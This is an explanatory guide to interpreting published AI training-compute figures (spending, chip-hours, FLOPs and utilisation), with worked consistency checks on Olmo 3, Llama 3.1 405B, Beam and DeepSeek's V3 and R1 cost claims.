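# How to read AI developers' figures on training compute: spending, FLOPs and utilisation

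## Spending, chip-hours, FLOPs and utilisation: what each one measures

Training compute is the computation used to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A modern language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values by passing trillions of pieces of text through the model. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. How much compute a developer can afford strongly influences how capable the model becomes, so investors, researchers and lawmakers are interested in the amount.

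Developers publish figures in several units: dollars, chip-hours, arithmetic operations, a share of a research budget, or a multiple of what an earlier model needed. Converting one into another takes extra information. For example, the amount of arithmetic that $40 million buys can vary several-fold with the price of the chips and how busy they are. Some figures cover only the run that produced a released model, while others include everything the company tried along the way, which can also change the total several-fold.

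### From small experiments to a released model

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes its data, code and training logs along with its models, which makes its work a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Work on such a model begins with much smaller ones, where mistakes waste little compute. The Olmo team compared candidate training data on models of up to 1 billion parameters, and developed the recipe for the 32-billion-parameter model on models of 7 billion or fewer. But very small models score no better than chance on many tests, so the team had to build a separate set of tests to measure differences between weak models.

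The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and one on long documents. Ettinger and colleagues count both stages in their pretraining time of about 47 days.

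Post-training turns this predictor of text into something that answers questions and carries out tasks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into fine-tuning on example answers, tuning towards the answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable results. In RL the model makes many attempts at a task, known as rollouts, and training adjusts it according to their scores. Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version that reasons at length before answering. That included a first stage in which the team ran four copies side by side, each on 256 chips and with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments). Even the "final training run", meaning the pretraining and post-training behind a released model, can therefore include some experimentation.

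Research and development (R&D) compute includes more than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, also count experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, tests of ideas, and models that the company trains but never releases.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Developers run inference to serve customers, which is not part of research and development, but they also run it to write synthetic data, produce rollouts and test each new version. Ettinger and colleagues found that testing took a larger share of compute during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. A company's "training" budget may therefore pay for a good deal of inference.

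### Amounts and speeds

A chip-hour is one AI chip reserved for one hour, whether or not it is computing. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which is why many papers report GPU-hours.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOPs measure an amount of work, like kilometres travelled, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed.

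The abbreviation "FLOPS" can mean either a total number of operations or operations per second, depending on who is writing. NVIDIA, which makes the widely used H100 chip, uses it for operations per second. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) uses it for a total amount of compute. The open research group EleutherAI gives the speed of a set of chips in "FLOPs", with a small s. *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for Google's training software MaxText, uses "FLOPS/s", which read literally would mean operations per second per second. Epoch AI avoids the problem by writing FLOP for operations and FLOP/s for speed.

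The size of the number usually shows whether a writer means a speed or a total. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the format common for training. A speed of 10^25 FLOP/s would take ten billion such chips, so a figure of that size must be a total. Older papers sometimes express the total as a speed multiplied by a time. One "petaflop/s-day" is 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs.

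### Peak speed and utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum FLOP/s that a chip's maker states. Each chip has several peak speeds because the speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store a number. NVIDIA lists the main version of the H100 at 34 trillion FLOP/s in a 64-bit format, 1,979 trillion in the 16-bit format BF16, and 3,958 trillion in 8 bits. The last two figures are marked with an asterisk because they assume sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip half the entries in a matrix because they are zero. Training normally doesn't use sparsity, which halves the BF16 figure to about 989 trillion, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. Using the listed BF16 figure instead would overstate the peak speed by a factor of two, and using the 8-bit figure would overstate it by a factor of four.

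Training runs fall well short of their chips' peak speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the number of FLOPs that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. According to MaxText, a job running at 25% MFU could in principle finish in a quarter of the time, although nobody reaches 100% in practice.

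MFU counts only the arithmetic the model itself needs. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. The chips perform these extra operations, but MFU leaves them out because they depend on how the program is written. Two teams can also count the model's own arithmetic differently, so small differences in reported MFU may mean little.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database of models, puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30–50%. Ettinger and colleagues report 41% for their larger model while training was in progress. Crashes and restarts lower the average over the whole training period.

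Generating text gets much less arithmetic out of a chip. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* calls the MFU of text generation naturally low. Serving many requests at once raises MFU, because the chip can use the same fetched parameters for several answers.

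### Counting FLOPs from the model

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate the FLOPs without knowing what hardware the developer used:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

generation FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave these approximations in studying how prediction errors shrink as models, data and compute grow. The 2 comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all the work in a transformer, the standard design for language models. For every token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter.

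Training begins with the same forward pass, which takes the same number of operations, and adds a backward pass that works out how to change the parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, derives the number of operations in the backward pass. At each layer, the program calculates how the model's error would change with each of the layer's parameters and with each number that entered the layer. The layer below needs the second result for its own parameters. Each of these two calculations is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass therefore takes 4 operations per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6.

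For the larger Olmo 3 model, the pretraining estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOPs.

The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the step called attention, which grow faster than the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, they outweigh the rest of the arithmetic only when a text is longer than eight times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). For a width of about 8,000, that is about 64,000 tokens. Most pretraining uses shorter stretches; Olmo 3 used 8,192 tokens at a time. MaxText puts attention's share of the arithmetic at roughly 10% for 8,000 tokens and perhaps 90% for 128,000, depending on the model. The rule is therefore good enough for ordinary pretraining but can greatly underestimate the arithmetic needed to train on very long texts.

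For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should use only the active parameters, the ones that take part in processing a given token, because these models contain many parallel blocks and send each token through only a few of them. If a model has 500 billion parameters and 25 billion are active, using the total overstates its FLOPs twentyfold. The token count should include repeats, so text that the model trains on twice is counted twice.

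### Counting FLOPs from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

FLOPs = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of iGPT-L, a 2020 image model whose developer said only that training took roughly 2,500 days of computing on V100 chips. A V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. At 30% utilisation, 2,500 chip-days come to about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOPs. Epoch AI assumed both the number format and the 30%, and at 50% the estimate would be two-thirds higher. When it has the details, Epoch AI prefers to calculate FLOPs from the model, because estimates from hardware usually involve a guess about utilisation.

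With full information, the two methods should roughly agree. EleutherAI equates them as achieved speed × time = 6 × parameters × tokens. A reader who knows everything except the utilisation can solve for it, and an impossible result, such as 120%, means that one of the published inputs is wrong or covers something different.

Money enters through one more formula:

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

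Denain and Wu converted FLOPs into dollars in two steps. They divided a model's FLOPs by the chip's peak speed, by utilisation and by 3,600 seconds to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. For pretraining, they used utilisation of roughly 15–35% and prices of roughly $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same number of FLOPs can give dollar figures almost five times apart. Quoting only the middle value makes a cost estimate based on FLOPs look more certain than it is.

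### One run in every unit

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the training run achieves 40% utilisation. These figures are invented, though the peak speed is close to an H100's.

The chip-hours are 10,000 × 90 × 24, or 21.6 million, and at $2 each they cost $43.2 million. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the FLOPs are 10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, about 3.1 × 10^25. That is enough to train a model with 260 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, since 6 × 260 billion × 20 trillion is also about 3.1 × 10^25.

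If the chips run at 10% utilisation instead, the bill does not change:

| | 40% utilisation | 10% utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours | 21.6 million | 21.6 million |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $43.2 million | $43.2 million |
| Achieved speed of the cluster | 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 1 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| FLOPs over 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Rent per 10^24 FLOPs | $1.4 million | $5.6 million |

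Low utilisation is not necessarily waste. If the 260-billion-parameter model generated text for the 90 days at 10% utilisation, it would produce about 15 trillion tokens, which might be the synthetic data or rollouts that the developer needs. Experiments tend to have low utilisation for other reasons. Denain and Wu mention failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

An activity's share of a compute budget can differ from its share of the FLOPs, because utilisation varies. If a company divides its chip-hours equally between a final run at 40% utilisation and experiments at 10%, the experiments account for half of the spending but only a fifth of the FLOPs. The gap may be widest between final runs and everything else, which is the comparison people most often want to make.

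The $2 rate is a round number, and a low one for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the invented bill would be $59 million or $76 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, reported a 40% rise in H100 rents, so the same run can cost quite different amounts a few months apart.

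Chip-hours aren't affected by changing prices, but they work well only for comparing runs on the same type of chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of NVIDIA's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. The B200 does far more arithmetic per hour than older chips, so a developer who switches to it could report fewer chip-hours for a larger run.

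### Rent, purchase and amortised cost

Many developers own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company, so there may be no hourly price to multiply chip-hours by. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers models released up to the end of 2023 and sets out other ways to estimate the cost. Its dollar amounts are out of date, but its methods still apply.

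Cloud rent is the simplest: chip-hours multiplied by the going rate. Acquisition cost is what a company would pay to buy the whole cluster, including servers and networking. Amortised cost spreads the purchase over the chips' useful life and charges the run only for the value they lose while it lasts. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money. Cottier and colleagues estimated from past improvements that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. Their formula is

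amortised cost ≈ value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss that goes with the 72%.

Suppose each chip in the invented run cost $30,000 new, including its share of the servers and networking, and that training began as soon as the chips were bought. The cluster would cost $300 million to buy, and the 90-day run would use up about $24 million of its value, not counting electricity. Renting the same chips for those 90 days would cost $43 million. All three amounts are measures of spending on the same 3.1 × 10^25 FLOPs.

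The spread is just as wide for real models. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, and that the final training run cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy. Across the models they studied, estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as amortised ones. They recommended amortised cost for leading models, arguing that public cloud prices overstate what large developers pay. Amortised cost is a sensible measure for a company with its own data centres, but for a company that rents, the rent is the actual expense. The purchase price is a better guide to how much capital a newcomer would have to raise.

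None of the three includes salaries. When Cottier and colleagues examined the whole development of four models, research and engineering staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost, including the company shares they received as part of their pay. The method left out the cost of data-centre buildings and of obtaining training data.

### Questions to ask of any figure

The Olmo 3 paper gives a cost of $2.75 million and explains it well enough to show readers what to look for in other cost figures.

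The developer measured time here, and the dollar figure was calculated from it. A cluster of 1,024 H100s was set aside for about 56 days, or 1.38 million chip-hours, and Ettinger and colleagues assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour. At the October 2026 transaction price, the same work would cost $3.8 million.

The 56 days include crashes, repeated post-training runs and testing of the finished model, but not the earlier work on smaller models that produced the recipe. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the whole development of a large model in the early 2020s, including failed attempts and evaluation, took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, though they had evidence from only a few projects. A company's total research spending can exceed its spending on final runs by a larger factor, because it also covers basic research and models that are never released.

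The $2.75 million covers only Olmo 3 Think 32B. It excludes the 7-billion-parameter models and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which the team made by continuing the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips. That extension would cost about $226,000 at the same price. As the cost of Olmo 3.1, this figure would be far too low, because it omits the pretraining. Epoch AI's database includes the pretraining of a base model in its totals for this reason.

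Company accounts report spending by quarter or year, rather than from the start to the end of a training run, and the spending on a model usually comes months before its release. Denain and Wu therefore matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it will match some of the spending to the wrong models.

A figure's reliability also depends on who produced it. The Olmo team was reporting on its own cluster, but outsiders often have to infer the chips, the training time or the utilisation, which can lead to large errors. In Epoch AI's database, an estimate rated "confident" may still be off by a factor of three in either direction, and one rated "speculative", such as the estimate for GPT-4, may be off by a factor of about thirty.

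## Llama 3.1 405B: checking a FLOP count against chip-hours and utilisation

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Far stronger models have come out since, but few large developers have disclosed as much about a training run. Meta published the FLOP count, the chip-hours and the utilisation, so readers can check whether the three figures are consistent.

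### The published figures

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that pretraining covered 15.6 trillion tokens and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. The model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter to process each token, so the parameter formula can use all 405 billion.

Meta listed 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model in its model card, a summary sheet that developers release with a model. Two smaller models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, took another 8.5 million, for a family total of 39.3 million.

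Utilisation varied with the number of chips and the length of the texts:

| Chips | Text length in tokens | Speed per chip | MFU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 trillion FLOP/s | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 trillion FLOP/s | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 trillion FLOP/s | 38% |

The technology site Notebookcheck took the wrong figures from these documents when it gave 39.3 million chip-hours for the largest model and about 54 days as its pretraining time. The 39.3 million covers all three models, and the 54 days are only a period in which Meta counted breakdowns. Even if all 16,384 chips had worked from the first day, the largest model's 30.84 million chip-hours would have taken 78 days.

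### The check, step by step

The parameter formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOPs, which matches Meta's figure. The match is weak evidence that the figure is right, since Meta may well have used the same formula. But it does show that the figure covers only pretraining on 15.6 trillion tokens, not post-training or earlier experiments.

The 30.84 million chip-hours equal 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 FLOPs in that time. Dividing the training FLOP count of 3.79 × 10^25 by this gives a utilisation of about 35%, below the 38–43% that Meta reported.

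At 400 trillion FLOP/s, the middle of the three speeds, 3.79 × 10^25 FLOPs would take 26.3 million chip-hours, 4.5 million fewer than Meta's total.

The same division can be used to spot wrong inputs. With 39.3 million chip-hours, utilisation would be 27%. With 54 days on 16,384 chips, it would be 50%, which is higher than Meta achieved in any configuration.

### Where 4.5 million chip-hours could have gone

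Meta's records directly support one explanation, which is that training was often interrupted. All the chips work together on the same training step, so a single failure can stop the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, about one every three hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for firmware upgrades and similar work. Among the other 419, faulty GPUs caused 148 and GPU memory failures caused 72. Software bugs, network equipment and unplanned maintenance caused most of the rest.

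Software handled nearly all the restarts automatically, and useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The chips stay reserved while a job restarts, so the lost time adds chip-hours but no FLOPs. Even if Meta lost 10% of the time, that would account for 3.1 million chip-hours and leave 1.4 million unexplained.

A later stage of pretraining could account for that remainder. The 15.6 trillion tokens cover only the standard stage, which used texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Meta then trained the model on about 800 billion more tokens to handle texts of up to 131,072 tokens. By the parameter formula, this stage took 1.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, or 1.4 million chip-hours at 380 trillion FLOP/s. Together with a 10% loss to interruptions, that matches the gap almost exactly.

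The fit is partly luck, because the formula leaves out attention. In benchmark instructions for the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOPs for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula gives. Meta's engineers probably included attention when they calculated their 400 trillion FLOP/s, since they refer to a definition of MFU that normally has a term for it. If they did, the check should include it too, and the result rises from 35% to about 38%. Meta also prevented the model from comparing tokens in separate documents, which reduces the computation, so attention adds at most 9%.

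Early training may also have been slower. For the first 2.87 trillion tokens, Meta used batches (the text the model processes between adjustments) at most half as large as those used for the published speeds, and small batches tend to leave chips idle. But Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) mention in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* that Meta added chips as pretraining went on, and small batches are less of a problem for a smaller cluster.

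Finally, the 30.84 million GPU-hours might include post-training, since Meta describes them as the total GPU time "required for training each model". In each of the six post-training rounds, the team had a model write 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the best. Meta published no compute figure for post-training.

| Possible explanation | Chip-hours | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interruptions and restarts | Up to 3.1 million | Meta's figure for useful training time |
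| Training on long texts | At least 1.4 million | Meta's token count and speed |
| Attention in the main stage | Up to 2.4 million | NVIDIA's count for the same model |
| Small batches early on | Unknown | Meta's batch sizes, without speeds |
| Post-training | Unknown | Unclear wording in the model card |

The first three already add up to more than 4.5 million, so they can't all apply in full. The published figures are consistent with one another, but they aren't enough to work out how much each explanation contributed.

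Estimating FLOPs from chip-hours requires the average speed over all the chip-hours, but developers usually report the speed when training is going well. Multiplying 30.84 million chip-hours by peak speed and 41% utilisation gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is almost a fifth too high.

### MFU and other measures of utilisation

Researchers at Google introduced MFU in 2022 in their paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. A team can calculate it from the rate at which training gets through text:

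MFU = tokens per second × FLOPs per token ÷ (chips × peak speed)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the FLOPs per token as 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × text length, where the second term covers attention. If a program performs unnecessary arithmetic, it processes fewer tokens per second, so its MFU falls.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all the operations the chips performed, including repeated ones. PaLM reached 46.2% MFU and 57.8% HFU on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, according to *MLSYSIM* (2026), so the chips performed 125 operations for every 100 the model needed.

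The extra operations come mainly from recomputing intermediate results that the program discarded to save memory. Recomputing everything takes another forward pass, which adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) found that this added 39% to the time for one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model. The engineers instead recomputed only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic, and split some of the remaining stored results between chips. This cut a training step for a trillion-parameter model from 94 seconds to 71. MFU was 56.3% and HFU 57.0%, so the chips were repeating very little arithmetic.

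A program that does a lot of recomputation can have a high HFU and still train slowly, so MFU is the better measure of progress. For Llama 3.1, the two should be almost equal in the main stage because Meta avoided recomputation there.

Unlike MFU, the "GPU utilisation" on monitoring dashboards usually measures the share of time in which a chip was running any program, even one that was mostly waiting for data. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that it can stay high while MFU drops if memory is the bottleneck. A dashboard can therefore show 95% when MFU is 20%.

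Companies may also use "utilisation" for the share of their chips that are running jobs. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's TPUs, separately measures how much of the fleet's capacity goes to jobs that have all the chips they need, how much of that time produces progress that is saved, and how close the program comes to its ideal speed. It then multiplies the three measures together.

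Meta's cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, but pretraining Llama 3.1 405B used at most 16,384 of them. Assuming that the whole cluster worked on the model throughout, at 41% MFU, would overestimate the FLOPs by roughly 75%.

### What slows pretraining down

At two bytes each, the model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, too much for a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. In the 16,384-chip configuration, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 chips and trained 128 copies on different texts. It divided each copy's chips into 16 groups of 8. Each group held some of the layers, and its 8 chips shared the arithmetic for each of those layers.

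The 8 chips have to combine their partial results before they can continue, and they do no useful arithmetic while they wait. Meta kept such groups inside a single server, where connections are fastest, but communication still caused significant delays. In tests on about 2,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues increased speed by roughly 10% by splitting each layer between 4 chips instead of 8. Using fewer chips per layer requires more memory on each chip, so it isn't always possible.

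The 16 groups work like an assembly line. At the start of each step, the last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and at the end the groups finish at different times. Engineers reduce the idle time by cutting each copy's batch into many pieces, so that the line fills up quickly. They can also give each group several separate slices of the model. The idle time is then

idle time ÷ computing time = (groups − 1) ÷ (pieces × slices per group)

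Chu and colleagues measured 12% idle time with 16 pieces and 5% with 32. This explains most of the difference between the first two rows of Meta's utilisation table. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it doubled the number of copies of the model but kept the total batch at 16 million tokens. Each copy got half as much text per step, so idle time rose and MFU fell from 43% to 41%. Adding chips can therefore shorten a training run while raising its total chip-hours.

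Memory limits reduce utilisation indirectly, by forcing a program to recompute intermediate results or to spread the model over more chips. The first group of chips also had to store the vocabulary, and ran short of memory while later groups had plenty. Meta therefore changed the model's design, removing one layer from the first group and one from the last, so the model has 126 layers instead of 128. With the load better balanced, the engineers could turn recomputation off. On a scaled-down version, this raised speed by 17.5%.

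Chips also lost time when training on long texts. Meta divided each text of 131,072 tokens between 16 chips. Because the model compares tokens only within a document, a chip that received part of a long document had much more work than one that received several short documents. The slowest chip spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest. Communication between the chips sharing a text took up 7.64% of the running time, and about two-thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest chip. The cluster was also 1–2% slower in the middle of the day, when the heat made the chips reduce their speed.

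### Utilisation in 2026

Meta's 41% utilisation was typical for a large dense model on H100s. Narayanan gives the same figure for Nemotron-4 340B, which NVIDIA trained on 6,144 H100s, as do Ettinger and colleagues for the larger Olmo 3 model. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, with parallel blocks spread over many chips, so training them involves more communication for each unit of useful arithmetic.

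Reflection AI, a US developer, published unusually complete figures in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Pretraining MFU was 21% when the run was going steadily and 18% on average. These percentages are about half of Meta's, but Reflection used a newer chip, NVIDIA's GB300, which has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. At 21% MFU, each chip performed about 470 trillion FLOP/s, more than the 400 trillion per chip for Llama 3.1.

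The check that left a gap for Llama 3.1 nearly matches the reported figures for Beam. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs by the parameter formula. The 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOPs in the 21.9 days of pretraining, so overall utilisation was about 13%. Reflection reported that 77% of the time went to steps that the final model kept. Multiplying the average MFU of 18% by 77% gives 14%, close to the 13% from the check. The other 23% of the time includes 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work.

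Reflection also found a loss that Meta's figures may not include. The job recovered from 103 interruptions, typically restarting in about ten minutes, but the chips took a median of 50 minutes to reach 95% of full speed. These slow periods, which Reflection counted as training time, lowered average MFU from 21% to 18%. If Meta measured its 38–43% at steady speed, slow restarts could be another reason why the check gives 35%.

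Other recent reports show how much utilisation figures depend on when they are measured. In *EngGPT2* (2026), one training phase averaged 21% MFU but peaked at 31%. Benchmark figures can be higher still. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 for the design of DeepSeek-V3, more than two and a half times Beam's steady speed on the same type of chip. The comparison is rough because those tests used a different model and forced an even spread of tokens over the experts, which a real model has to learn.

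The number format can change the percentage too. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth in an 8-bit format. On H100s, that would be 39% of the 16-bit peak but 20% of the 8-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that with 4-bit training, MFU measured against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100%.

### High MFU and good models

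At the same peak speed, a higher MFU means more training FLOPs from the same number of chip-hours. MFU doesn't measure the quality of the data or how well the model's design uses the arithmetic. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% MFU on H100s, compared with Meta's 41%, for training models with about 7 billion parameters. Small models are easier to run efficiently because they need less splitting across chips, but a higher MFU doesn't make them more capable than a model with 405 billion parameters.

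A team may have good reason to choose a design with lower MFU. Meta moved to a mixture of experts for Llama 4 because it gives better quality than a dense model for a fixed number of training FLOPs. The switch improves quality per chip-hour if the gain in quality per FLOP is larger than the loss in FLOPs per chip-hour.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) examines this trade-off with small mixture-of-experts models on 64 GPUs. One design, with 5.6 billion active parameters, made fewer prediction errors for the same FLOPs, up to about 10^22. A larger one had higher MFU and got about 1.2 times as much computation out of the same hardware. To compare the designs by the hardware time they used, the researchers divided each model's FLOPs by its MFU, which gives the FLOPs the hardware could have performed at peak speed during the run. A run of 10^22 FLOPs at 20% MFU takes as much hardware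 time as one of 2 × 10^22 at 40%, so the better choice is the run that produces the better model.

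## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what the $5.6 million and $294,000 figures cover

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI developer that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, in 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts language model, and put its training cost at $5.576 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025, and in September 2025 DeepSeek put its training cost at $294,000. Both figures are chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price per hour. Neither covers all the research behind the models, and the R1 figure also excludes the cost of training V3.

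### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at $2 each.

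The figure estimates what a customer would have paid to rent the same chip-hours at that price. Nobody paid this amount, because DeepSeek did not rent the servers, as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out.

The chip-hours may also be calculated rather than measured. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the 2,048 chips, which gives the same rate. The published total therefore includes almost no time for breakdowns and restarts, which took up to 10% of the time for Llama 3.1. Either V3's run had unusually few interruptions, or DeepSeek multiplied a steady speed by the number of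 tokens. If it did the latter, the real total would be somewhat higher, though probably not by enough to matter in the dispute that followed.

The research that DeepSeek left out matters more. In the same paragraph that gives the $5.576 million, DeepSeek says the figure covers only V3's "official training" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see what difference it makes.

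Some of these experiments were large. Before relying on 8-bit arithmetic for V3, DeepSeek used it to train models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each on roughly 1 trillion tokens, and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger model resembled DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. Two runs of that size, one in each format, would take about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 8% of V3's pretraining compute. These runs tested only one technique, and Zhao and colleagues describe a similar process for V3's attention design and its method of assigning tokens to experts.

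The 5,000 hours of post-training also seem to leave out some of the computing V3 needed. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of a model in the R1 series. Training R1 itself later took 147,000 chip-hours, so the 5,000 hours can hardly include training the model V3 learned from.

### The reaction in January 2025

In an early comparison, Willison's *DeepSeek v3* set DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours beside the 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many. The comparison is sensible because both figures mainly cover a final training run, and the two types of chip have the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic.

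A month later, many people were treating the $5.6 million as the price of building a leading AI company. DeepSeek's chat app reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia and Broadcom lost a combined $800 billion in market value, according to NBC DFW. Its report did quote DeepSeek's list of what the $5.6 million excludes. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributed Nvidia's share of the fall, a record $600 billion, to the belief that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the resources that big technology companies use. DeepSeek had then published a cost only for V3.

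In the essay *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost US companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20–40 million, it cost about four to seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Amodei was defending both his company and US export controls, and he didn't explain what his figure included. He did, however, compare one model's training cost with another's, whereas the "billions" were what whole companies had spent.

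Timing explains part of the remaining gap. According to Amodei, V3 came close to the performance of US models that were 7–10 months older. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls fourfold each year. Over 7–10 months, that alone would reduce the cost by a factor of roughly two to three.

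### R1's $294,000 and the cost of the whole path

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model. The $294,000 figure appeared in September 2025, in the supplementary material to the version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) published in *Nature*.

The training used 512 H800s. DeepSeek first spent about 198 hours on R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and then about 80 hours on R1 itself. Multiplied by 512, these come to 101,000 and 41,000 chip-hours. Creating examples for fine-tuning took another 5,000. The total is 147,000, and DeepSeek again assumed $2 per chip-hour. (The paper also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days". Four full days would add some $16,000.)

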